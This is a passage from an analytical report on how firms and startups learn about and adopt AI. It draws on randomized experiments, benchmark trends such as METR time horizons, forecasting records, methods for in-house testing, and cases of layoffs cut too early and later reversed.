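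The trial also measured only how much the startups did, not how well they did it. thinkingaides points to a startup that used an AI agent instead of a clinical affairs specialist to write plans for medical trials, apparently with no expert to check them. If the agent misread a regulator's guidance, the mistake would probably surface long after the ten weeks. The treated startups responded faster and more widely, and some profited, but the trial ended too early to establish that their changes were sound.

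### Which startups gained

The researchers also found no larger gains from the workshops for founders with a technical background or for startups that were further ahead at the start. The main difference between startups was in customer acquisition, where the effect was 19.6 points larger among those that had no customers yet.

This is only weak evidence against Cohen and Levinthal, who would expect technically trained founders to gain more from the same lesson. Every startup in the trial received three hours of technical training a week, which may have given the less technical founders as much knowledge as they needed. The test was also imprecise. Comparing an effect between two halves of a sample has twice the random error of estimating it in the whole sample, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage for technical founders.

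The workshops took about an hour a week and changed how widely founders looked for uses of AI. This is good news for managers, because it means people can learn to search. But a habit that changes so quickly may not predict how a company will respond two years later, so an investor would need to know whether the founders kept looking after the programme ended before relying on it.

The result may not carry over to established organizations. A hospital can't reorganize its work over a weekend the way a team of four can, and some of its seemingly needless file handoffs may be safety checks. In the American factories that McElheran and colleagues studied, older plants often dropped their structured management practices when they adopted AI, and lost productivity. Advice to rebuild whole processes could harm a factory with many good ones, even if it helps a startup with few.

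### From believing to delegating

A founder who has found a use for AI must still decide whether to delegate the work to it. Innessa Colaiacovo and Koning studied this decision in *Delegating to AI*, a June 2026 Harvard Business School working paper, by surveying 199 founders of North American technology startups with an average of 16 employees. Two thirds of the startups sold something that included generative AI, so most of the founders were probably familiar with it. Buteau summarizes the paper in *ai delegation is a management choice not a capability test*.

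The founders who used AI gave widely varying estimates of how many more employees they would need to produce the same work without it. The mean was 55% more and the median was 17%, and about 30% of founders said they would need no extra employees.

In the experiment, founders estimated how often AI could handle a customer service inquiry as well as a skilled person, and how likely they would be to give the work to a person, to a person working with AI, or to AI alone. Most preferred the combination, putting the likelihood at 74% for a person with AI, 42% for a person alone and 39% for AI alone. Colaiacovo and Koning then randomly assigned each founder to see either optimistic or pessimistic information about how well AI performs in customer service.

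Founders who saw the optimistic information rated AI's performance about 5 percentage points higher than those who saw the pessimistic information, and they were about 4 points more willing to delegate to AI alone. So on average, willingness to delegate followed belief quite closely. But founders who agreed about AI's abilities still differed widely in whether they would delegate. Among those who thought AI matched a skilled person on about half of inquiries, some would let it answer customers alone and others would not. Even after founders revised their estimates, their beliefs accounted for only a minority of the differences in their willingness to delegate.

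This makes a manager's opinion of AI a weaker predictor than it seems. An investor who asks managers how good the technology is will learn something about the average firm, but much less about which firms will hand work over to it. That may also depend on who is responsible for mistakes, how much the firm fears angering customers, or whether the founder likes to stay close to them. Some of these traits could be measurable, but the experiment didn't test them, or whether the founders who delegated more were right to do so. A founder who keeps a person answering the phone may be too cautious, or may know that losing one customer costs more than a month's salary.

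### Whether the person who learns can act

In larger organizations, the person who learns about an advance is often not the person who decides what to do about it. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, tested whether this matters in a large survey of German firms. He told randomly chosen respondents about documented productivity gains from AI and how many firms in their industry used it, then followed the firms over time. Both sceptics and enthusiasts came to expect more from AI, though they were no more certain of their estimates. A year later, the information had made firms more likely to use AI where the respondent had high decision authority.

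This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that a trait affects how firms act on news about AI, and it comes from established firms that adopted the technology. The evidence is weaker because Menkhoff randomized the information but not respondents' authority. Respondents with high authority may often be owners of small firms, who could differ from other managers in many ways, including how quickly they can buy software.

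The result also doesn't show that firms should spread authority more widely, because it concerns whether the people who learn about AI are the ones who decide. If the chief executive of a very centralized firm answers the survey, the firm can act on the information at once. A firm that delegates would do equally well if the information reached the right plant manager. An organization chart alone doesn't show whether the people who learn are the ones who decide, but one could measure this by asking who reads about new AI systems and what those people can approve without asking anyone.

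Middle managers can also block changes their superiors want. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed each of about 2,000 American and British managers one of three two-minute videos. One summarized research on how AI raises productivity, another covered evidence that AI displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

The productivity video had no significant effect on average, and Merritt and colleagues can rule out an average effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Most of these managers already thought well of AI, and about three quarters said their teams used it every week, so the video may have contained little that was new to them. The video did make managers more willing to argue for AI if their teams used it little or their executives gave it little support.

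The video about job losses had a much larger effect. It reduced managers' intention to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three viewers scored below the control group's average, compared with one in two in the control group. The video also reduced managers' staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations, so they did not intend to keep people instead of buying AI. Managers who had expected to hire in the coming year pulled back the most.

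Evidence that AI can replace workers led the managers to see fewer benefits and more risks in it. A manager who cared only about output might have become more interested, because such evidence is partly evidence that AI works. The same report of a capability shift might therefore lead a finance director to speed up adoption and a team leader to slow it down, and the firm's response would depend on which of them controls the work. Merritt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in Pakistani football factories, where workers resisted a cost-saving technology by misleading the owners about it.

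The managers answered on five-point scales just after the video, so these results give little evidence of how long the effect lasts. They came from Prolific, an online panel whose participants tend to be at ease with digital tools, and had to supervise only one person to qualify. Managers in a real firm would also hear from colleagues, customers and suppliers before deciding anything.

### Learning what rivals are doing

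Managers often learn about AI by watching other firms. Two large experiments tested what happens when managers receive accurate figures on how many similar firms use or have invested in it. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025, *The Innovation Race*) ran one in the Bank of Italy's annual survey of firms with at least 20 employees. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026, *Innovation without Borders*) ran the other in a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. In both, firms first guessed this number. A randomly chosen half then received the actual figure, and all firms described their own plans.

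| | Italy | Twelve EU countries |
|---|---|---|
| Firms analysed | About 3,080 | 3,316 |
| Figure that half the firms received | Share of similar firms using AI or robots, or planning to by the end of 2024 | Share of similar firms that had invested in AI, at home and in Germany, France and Italy |
| Average underestimate beforehand | 24.6 points | 14 points at home, 7 abroad |
| Plans without the figure | 48% planned to use predictive AI by 2027, 52% generative AI, 38% robots | 8.33% of the next year's investment would go to AI |
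| Effect of the figure | Predictive AI +2.1 points, generative AI −0.2, robots +6.7 | +1.8 points |

Firms in both experiments underestimated how far along their rivals were. In Italy, control firms expected only 19% of their competitors to be using AI or robots by 2027, although about half of the control firms planned to use generative AI by then. Part of the Italian gap may arise because the survey asked firms about current use but gave them a figure that included plans. Cullen and colleagues' online form also let most respondents go back and correct their first guess after seeing the answer, so the researchers used the control group's answers to estimate what the treated firms had originally believed.

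The Italian firms became more interested in robots, but there was no clear increase in their interest in AI. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out modest increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI. Cullen and colleagues suggest that so many firms already planned to use AI that there was little room for an increase, and that firms may be wary of following rivals who are mostly still experimenting. Another possible reason is that the figure combined AI with robots, so firms could not tell how many of their rivals used AI.

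The European firms did plan to spend more on AI. The figure they were given covered only AI, and they were asked what share of their investment would go to it, which could rise even at a firm that had already adopted AI. The increase came mainly from firms that had most underestimated how many of their rivals were investing in AI. Baumann and colleagues estimate that a firm raises the AI share of its planned investment by 0.57 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the share of domestic competitors it expects to invest in AI. Learning that more foreign firms were investing had no significant effect, even inside the European single market.

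AI capabilities shift in much the same way everywhere, so if firms treated rivals' behaviour purely as evidence about what AI can do, a French firm's experience should interest a Portuguese one at least a little. Baumann and colleagues offer two explanations for the home bias. Domestic firms may work under more similar conditions, so their choices are more informative, or they may be the competitors that a firm fears.

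### Adaptation or imitation

Following a rival can be a good response. If a rival has tried AI and kept it, the tool probably works in that line of business. If the rival can now charge less, a firm may have to respond whatever it thinks of the tool. But if firms invest mainly because others do, a whole industry can adopt AI without anyone checking the results. Reports of firms that followed a fashion and regretted it are a separate kind of evidence.

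The experiments give some support to both explanations. In Baumann and colleagues' data, firms reacted more strongly to domestic rivals where the market was less concentrated, which suggests fear of competitors. In Italy, the effect on plans for robots was somewhat larger in more concentrated markets, where firms should have less to fear, so they were probably also learning something. The Italian differences were too imprecise to be statistically significant, though. Menkhoff found that German firms that already used AI cut their prices after learning how many competitors used it, which looks like a reaction to competition. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business. They presumably took the news as a sign that AI is profitable, since learning only that they were behind should not have made them more optimistic.

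Firms in the European experiment showed little sign of panic. They corrected their estimates of rivals' investment in both directions, and those that had guessed too high lowered theirs. They also adjusted cautiously, giving the new figure about a third of the weight in their revised beliefs and their own earlier guess about two thirds.

A firm can know accurately how many of its rivals have bought AI and still misjudge the technology, because adoption is weak evidence that AI has helped them. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, most firms used AI, but few executives had seen any effect on sales per employee.

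A rough calculation from the Italian estimates shows how imitation could spread an investment whether or not it earns back its cost. Cullen and colleagues estimate that a firm's chance of planning to use robots rises by 0.704 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in the share of competitors it expects to adopt advanced technology. If firms' expectations always matched actual adoption, a subsidy that persuaded 10 firms in 100 to buy robots would lead about 7 more to follow, then 5 more, until about 34 had bought them. In the experiment, firms adjusted their expectations by much less than the news implied, and at that rate the total would be nearer 14.

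The INSEAD workshops showed startup founders how particular companies had reorganized their work. Founders could compare those examples with their own firms and try out an idea the same week. That seems a better basis for adaptation than a percentage, although nobody has compared the two kinds of information in the same firms. But the workshops presented companies whose methods had worked, and a course that also covered failed reorganizations might have led to fewer but better new uses of AI.

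### What remains untested

None of these experiments randomized a lasting trait, so their evidence about traits comes from comparing different kinds of firm, as in a survey. Only Menkhoff's finding on decision authority links a trait of established firms to what they later did.

Stated plans may also not predict what firms do. Respondents who have just learned that their rivals are ahead may feel they should promise something. Cullen and colleagues think such pressure is unlikely to explain their results, because it should have raised plans for AI as well as for robots. But they accept that firms may forget, run out of money or change their minds, and they hope to check the plans against later surveys and tax records.

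The experiments also provide little evidence about how firms respond to hype, because the figures on rivals were real and the reports of productivity gains came from published research. But the founders in Colaiacovo and Koning's study moved towards whichever message they received, optimistic or pessimistic, which suggests that exaggerated reports would have some effect even on people who work with AI every day.

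Most importantly, these studies did not test a change in AI itself. Both groups in the INSEAD trial had the same models, and the survey respondents learned about systems that already existed. A software supplier could run a closer test by recording its customers' traits, giving a randomly chosen half of them a new model three months before the rest, and doing the same with an update that improves benchmark scores but adds nothing useful to their work. Researchers could then see which customers changed their work after the first release but not after the second.

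## Capability tests and forecasts: telling a real advance from hype

Most organizations hear about a new AI model through an announcement that lists its scores on public tests. These scores are a poor guide to whether the model will help with an organization's own work, but they are more useful for deciding how often the organization should check this for itself.

### How fast the measures move

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress. Its staff give AI models tasks, mostly in software, and rate each task by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to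 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A year has room for 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.3 doublings, and 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10.

| Time between reviews | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 2 years | 100 times |

A company that reviews AI once a year, when it sets its budget, will therefore face a roughly tenfold change each time. Growth used to be slower. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is a little over threefold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, noted the faster rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

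The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In its January 2026 update, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the human times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow that much in just over four months, so the error is tolerable for a manager planning two years ahead.

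A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon doesn't make the model ten times as useful, and it doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

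Scores on a single test can move even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle environment in it, while the leading AI models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An organization that concluded in spring that AI could not handle unfamiliar puzzles would have been wrong by November.

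### Why a high score may not help

The two November scores differ because the same model had a different setup each time, meaning the instructions, tools and software around it. An office that types questions into a chat window has a weaker setup than either. Which score matters depends on what the organization wants to know. A firm choosing a tool should look at results from a setup its own staff could run, while a bank worried about fraudsters should look at the best setup a fraudster could build.

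Tests also become less reliable over time. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was for a time a standard measure of coding skill. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the test had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (recounted on Epoch AI's 2026 page about the test). The first fault inflates scores and the second depresses them, so an outsider can't tell which way to correct. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records that forecasters use, reports that new versions of a test don't always keep the old scale, testers change their procedures, and many of the data points come from a small number of sources. With so few sources, two news stories about AI progress may rest on the same measurement.

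A more lasting problem is that researchers mostly test what they can check. Developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks with a clear right answer, such as writing code that runs, and these tasks are also convenient tests. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. In November, METR added some open-ended tasks of its own, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

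Work inside an organization can also be hard when the task itself is simple. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton et al., 2026) gives the example of a personnel officer who has to work out employees' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, some of whom contradict each other, and some of the information may be confidential. Of the 522 prominent tests examined in the paper, only 118 (23%) claimed to include any such condition. Most tests give the model the goal, the facts and the authority to act, which an employee often has to obtain.

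OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how coding agents are speeding up the company's research, and Udinmwen (2026) summarizes the results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. A single average for "AI research" would have hidden that variation, which managers need to know about when deciding where to use the agents.

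Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with the public trend, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He estimated from benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 should manage 26.7 hours. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. When he compared the same models, the gap shrank to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Those ratios are rough, because Naam converted a general index of test scores into hours instead of using METR's own measurements, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anybody. Even a gap a quarter of that size would matter a great deal to an organization planning to let AI work unsupervised.

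### Which way forecasts have erred

Forecasters have mostly expected AI test scores to rise more slowly than they did. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions that had been settled. Four were about AI. On those, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. The superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and it did reach that level.

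The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they weren't cautious about everything new. However, the four AI questions largely reflect one advance in language models, so the errors on them are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be.

Other comparisons also found that forecasters underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, to rise from 44% to 57.1%. It reached 67.5%, and forecasters underestimated progress again in a 2023 contest. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated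 progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and by a modest amount. What they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Extending the trend in past scores is a reasonable alternative to asking people for forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat this method across all 38 questions. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, shows that the method would also have underestimated the latest year of progress. A manager might treat the trend line as a cautious forecast.

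It is hard to correct a forecast by the right amount after a past error. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, is by a METR employee who predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model was measured at roughly 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the employee raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original forecast. The comparison may be unfair to the revised forecast, since METR had moved to harder tasks by then, but one surprising measurement with such a wide margin of error was weak evidence for a fourfold increase.

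Bold public predictions about work, by contrast, have usually been too early. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small scorecard of hand-picked claims, lists five whose outcomes are now known. The prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The other four were too early, and three of those concerned jobs: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for being bold are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the gap between public tests and internal results. Organizations should probably expect their own work to change later than AI companies predict, even as test scores rise faster than most experts forecast.

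### How to run an in-house test

An organization can see past much of the hype by testing AI on its own work. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when its maker validated it, but in use it missed two thirds of cases.

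Suppose a caseworker at a public office takes 30 minutes to check whether an applicant qualifies for a grant. A reasonable test has five steps.

1. Staff collect about 60 real applications from the past, including awkward ones with missing papers or contradictory dates. A set of tidy cases would repeat the main fault of the public tests.
2. They write down the correct decisions and the marking rules before any model sees an application, and keep both away from the vendor. This prevents the vendor from tuning its product to the test, and stops staff from finding reasons afterwards to accept a wrong answer.
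3. Caseworkers who haven't seen these applications decide them too, under normal conditions. A colleague marks all the answers without knowing which came from AI. If caseworkers turn out to be right 80% of the time, an AI score of 85% looks quite different from how it would look alone.
4. Somebody adds up the full cost, including fees, setup, checking the AI's answers and redoing the wrong ones.
5. The office repeats the test at each major release and records the date and the setup. It adds fresh applications each time, and replaces easy ones once models get nearly everything right.

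The fourth step often decides the matter. Suppose a caseworker needs 30 minutes to process an application without AI and 20 minutes to check one the AI has processed, and the AI gets 75% of them right. Checking every application and redoing a quarter of them takes 20 + 0.25 × 30 = 27.5 minutes on average, so the office saves two and a half minutes per application. In general, if checking catches every mistake, AI saves time only when its success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the time the job takes without AI. Here that is 20 ÷ 30, or 67%. A programmer whose software checks new code in seconds can save time with a model that fails half the time, which is one reason programmers adopted AI so early.

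Sixty applications give only a rough answer. If the AI gets 45 of them right, its true success rate could plausibly be between 63% and 84%, which includes the 67% at which it stops being worthwhile. With 240 applications and the same success rate, the range would be 69% to 80%. A small office could run the first batch now and expand it only if the result is close to 67%.

### When to act on the result

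No test is perfect, so the office still needs a rule for acting on what it finds. Suppose that 2 in 10 announced advances really matter to an organization, and that its test passes 80% of those and 10% of the rest. These are invented figures, but the arithmetic works for any others. Out of 100 announcements:

| | Test passes | Test fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advance matters | 16 | 4 | 20 |
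| The advance doesn't matter | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Before the test, the probability that the advance matters is 0.2. After a pass it rises to 16 ÷ 24, or 0.67, and after a fail it drops to 4 ÷ 76, or 0.05.

Whether an organization should act on that probability, p, depends on F, the cost of acting for nothing, and M, the cost of missing a real advance. The expected loss is (1 − p) × F from acting and p × M from waiting, so acting is cheaper when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). An organization that would waste $200,000 on a needless change and lose $600,000 by missing a real advance has a threshold of 0.25 and should act only after a pass.

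With these figures, the test affects the decision only if M lies between half of F and 18 times F. Below that range, even a pass doesn't justify acting. Above it, the organization should act whatever the result, so it could skip the test.

Missing a real danger often has a very high cost (M). A bank might test whether cloned voices can fool its telephone staff and find that they can't. Replacing its whole system for identifying callers would cost $500,000, and missing a real threat would cost $5 million, so the threshold is 0.09. The probability that the threat is real is still 0.05 after the test, which is too low to justify the replacement. But if telling staff to ring customers back before large transfers would cost $20,000 and prevent $3 million of the loss, the threshold for that step is only 0.007, so the bank should take it. It can drop the rule later if the threat doesn't appear.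 Cheap, reversible steps are worth taking at probabilities too low to justify an expensive, permanent one.

A large enough M can seem to justify precautions against anything. An honest starting estimate of how often such alarms are real guards against this. If the rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 5, the probability that an alarm is real after a failed test is about 0.002, and even the call-back rule is no longer worthwhile. Organizations seldom know this rate at first, but they can learn it by listing the announcements they test and noting a year later which ones mattered.

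A failed test result also goes out of date. It applies to one model in one setup, and at the current pace the time horizon triples within six months, so a bank can infer very little about current models from last year's result.

### Which organizations can test

Several of the candidate traits make testing easier. Organizations that invested earlier in digital systems are more likely to have past work in a form that software can read, which testing requires. Testing also requires people who can tell a right answer from a plausible one. Structured management practices help because an office that already tracks its error rate has half of the human baseline it needs for comparison. Spare resources matter less than one might expect, since 60 applications at 30 minutes each take a caseworker 30 hours. Most organizations can spare that time once, but many small ones can't spare it every few months.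 Decision authority determines whether the result has any effect, because a test may change nothing if nobody has to act on it. A tester who reports to the manager who chose the product also has a reason to find that it works.

Before a shift happens, an outsider can check whether a company runs capability tests. An investor could ask to see the last three dated results and ask whether any purchase changed because of them. Those records are harder to fake than a statement about AI strategy, though a company can always run a test for show.

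The evidence that organizations with such tests respond better is suggestive, not direct. The software company Box tests each new model together with its own code before switching, and OpenAI found large differences between tasks that a public score would not have shown. But both have skilled staff and money, and might respond well without any test. Testing is easier to study than most of the other traits because researchers can assign it. They could build a ready-made test for, say, 200 housing associations, give it to a random half, and compare how often the tools each group bought were still in use and saving time two years later.

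## Reports of overreaction: early layoffs, abandoned projects and lost expertise

Organizations that act on an AI advance without testing it on their own work sometimes cut staff because of what AI might soon do, buy systems they have no use for, or commit to one tool or supplier too early. Journalists cover the layoffs most thoroughly because companies usually have to announce them but can keep quiet about a bad software contract.

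### Cutting staff before AI can do the work

Many companies that cut jobs because of AI are acting on what they expect it to do. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) drew this conclusion in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* from a survey that, according to Tom's Hardware, covered more than 1,000 executives in December 2025.

It is less clear how common such cuts are. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) covers a KPMG survey in which 9% of the chief executives of large American companies planned AI-related job cuts that year, while 55% expected AI to make them hire more. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* cites a Mercer survey in which 99% of chief executives expected at least some cuts within two years. The surveys asked about different periods, and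 Mercer's figure includes cuts of any size.

Announced layoffs are also a poor measure of overreaction. By August 2026, American employers had blamed AI for 116,175 of the 529,914 job cuts they had announced that year, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026). But Microsoft and Meta said they needed to cut staff to free up cash while they spent heavily on AI, as *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) points out. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also accused some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Companies that cut staff for either reason have not necessarily misjudged what AI can do.

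In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer service jobs. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, but the staff union said calls were rising (People Matters, *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*). The union also said managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. Within weeks, the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

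Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week works out to only about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 workers, or one every 50 minutes. Unless those calls were unusually long or the workers had other duties, the bank was cutting far more labour than the bot had saved.

The payments company Klarna is the most famous case, but it reversed course less than many people think. It said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents, and in February 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could already do every job that people do. Three months later he admitted that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. But Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that its new recruitment drive had by then produced two freelance agents, and that Klarna still didn't replace most employees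 who left. Computer Weekly reported that by the third quarter of 2025, Klarna's revenue was more than double that of the same quarter of 2022, while its workforce had shrunk from about 5,500 to under 3,000. Klarna was wrong about the quality of support AI could provide, but it may well have been right that it could grow with far fewer people.

Reversals continued in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reported that the research firm Forrester estimates 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester also forecasts that companies will quietly reverse half of those layoffs by hiring abroad or at lower pay. Experts who spoke to Bussewitz blamed poorly documented procedures and work that job descriptions leave out, such as calming a tense team.

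It's unclear whether Ford, the best-known case of the year, belongs with the layoffs. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reported that the veteran engineers Ford brought in included former employees and people from suppliers, but didn't report that Ford had dismissed any of them to make way for AI. Ford also expanded its AI inspection system, which now uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants. Ford took three years to correct its mistake, while the Australian bank took only weeks because it could still offer its workers their old jobs.

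### What the failure rates count

Writers on wasted AI spending often quote three surveys. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's Project NANDA, stated that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. CIO Dive reported a jump in abandoned projects, based on a survey in S&P Global's *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (2025). *Australian AI readiness drops* (Page, 2026) covers the latest survey by Kyndryl, which runs computer systems for large organizations.

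| | Challapally and colleagues | S&P Global | Kyndryl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted figure | 95% get no return | 42% of companies abandoned most AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier | 28% saw an AI investment fail; 25% cancelled a major initiative |
| Who answered | People at 52 organizations, and 153 senior leaders at four conferences | 1,006 IT and business staff in North America and Europe | 3,700 senior leaders in 21 countries |
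| When | January to June 2025 | October and November 2024 | 2026 |
| What counted as failure | No "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit that users or executives had noticed | Dropping most initiatives, for whatever reason | The respondent's own judgment |

The 95% includes organizations that never ran a trial. Out of every 100, 60 had looked at AI systems built for a specific task, 20 had run a trial, and 5 had put one into successful use. So 40 never looked, and another 40 looked but decided against a trial, which may have been justified restraint. Among those that ran a trial, one in four succeeded, compared with four in five for general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

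Some of the remaining trials may have been unfinished, because the research lasted six months and large companies took nine months or longer to get from a trial to full use. The numbers are also small, since 5% of 52 organizations is two or three. Challapally and colleagues call their figures only "directionally accurate".

Each publisher also has something to sell. According to Virtualization Review (2025), Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents that can learn. Its report concludes that most projects fail because the tools don't learn. Kyndryl rebuilds computer systems, and it found that 64% of leaders think theirs need major rebuilding before they can support AI at scale. S&P Global sells market research, and the chipmaker AMD, which profits when companies buy AI hardware, distributes a reprint of S&P Global's report. These interests may affect which numbers the publishers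 put first, but they don't make the numbers false.

Organizations may also abandon more projects because they are attempting more. In the same S&P Global survey, the share of organizations using generative AI throughout the company rose from 13% to 27%. Kyndryl's survey recorded many failures, but 65% of its Australian leaders reported positive returns, 8 percentage points more than a year earlier.

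Abandoning a trial can be healthy. Suppose a company tries ten tools at $20,000 each, and each has a one-in-five chance of bringing in $300,000. On average it spends $200,000 and gains $600,000, while abandoning eight of the ten projects. A company that abandoned nothing would either be trying only safe ideas or continuing bad ones. How much a company spends before it stops, and whether anyone records the reason, matter more than how many projects it abandons. McDonald's tested AI order-taking at its drive-throughs for three years before giving up. That seems long, given that the system once put 260 Chicken McNuggets into a single order, but speech recognition was improving and the company may have had reason to hope for better results.

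### Fashion and the value of waiting

Companies may buy systems they don't need because other companies are buying them. In 1996 the management scholar Eric Abrahamson described management fashions, short-lived shared beliefs that a certain technique is the rational and modern way to manage. Consultants, business schools and the business press spread these beliefs. Managers often can't measure whether a technique works, but adopting it can show owners and colleagues that they are keeping up. When the fashion passes, they may drop the technique even where it works. Abrahamson and Gregory Fairchild later traced this pattern in quality circles, small groups of employees who met to solve problems at work. The business press praised quality circles widely around 1980 and lost interest within a few years.

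Investment in AI shows some signs of following fashion. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. Fear of rivals can still be reasonable, and the experiments that told firms about their competitors' adoption found signs of both learning and fear. The 95% figure could start the opposite fashion, in which companies give up AI projects because everyone has read that they fail.

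A company that doubts an advance can often wait, and waiting is most valuable when a choice is hard to undo, as Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain in their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can do its support team's work. Cutting the team now gains $1.2 million if AI can do the work, and loses $800,000 in departing customers and rehiring if it can't. Cutting now gains $200,000 on average, and the decision rule for acting on a test result would favour it at any probability above 40%.

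The company could instead run the AI alongside the team for six months and give up $300,000 of the possible gain. If the AI works, it then cuts the team and gains $900,000. If not, it keeps the team and loses almost nothing. Waiting gains $450,000 on average, and cutting now is better only if the chance of success is above 73%. If a mistaken cut cost just $100,000 to undo, cutting now would be better, with an average gain of $550,000.

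The usual objection to waiting is that a company can learn much of what it needs to know only by using AI, and one that stops trying may suffer the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described. The company in the example avoids this because it delays the layoffs and not the use of AI. But few people will reorganize their work while the old team is there to do it, so the company would still miss some of the benefits of reorganization, from which the startups in the INSEAD trial seem to have gained most.

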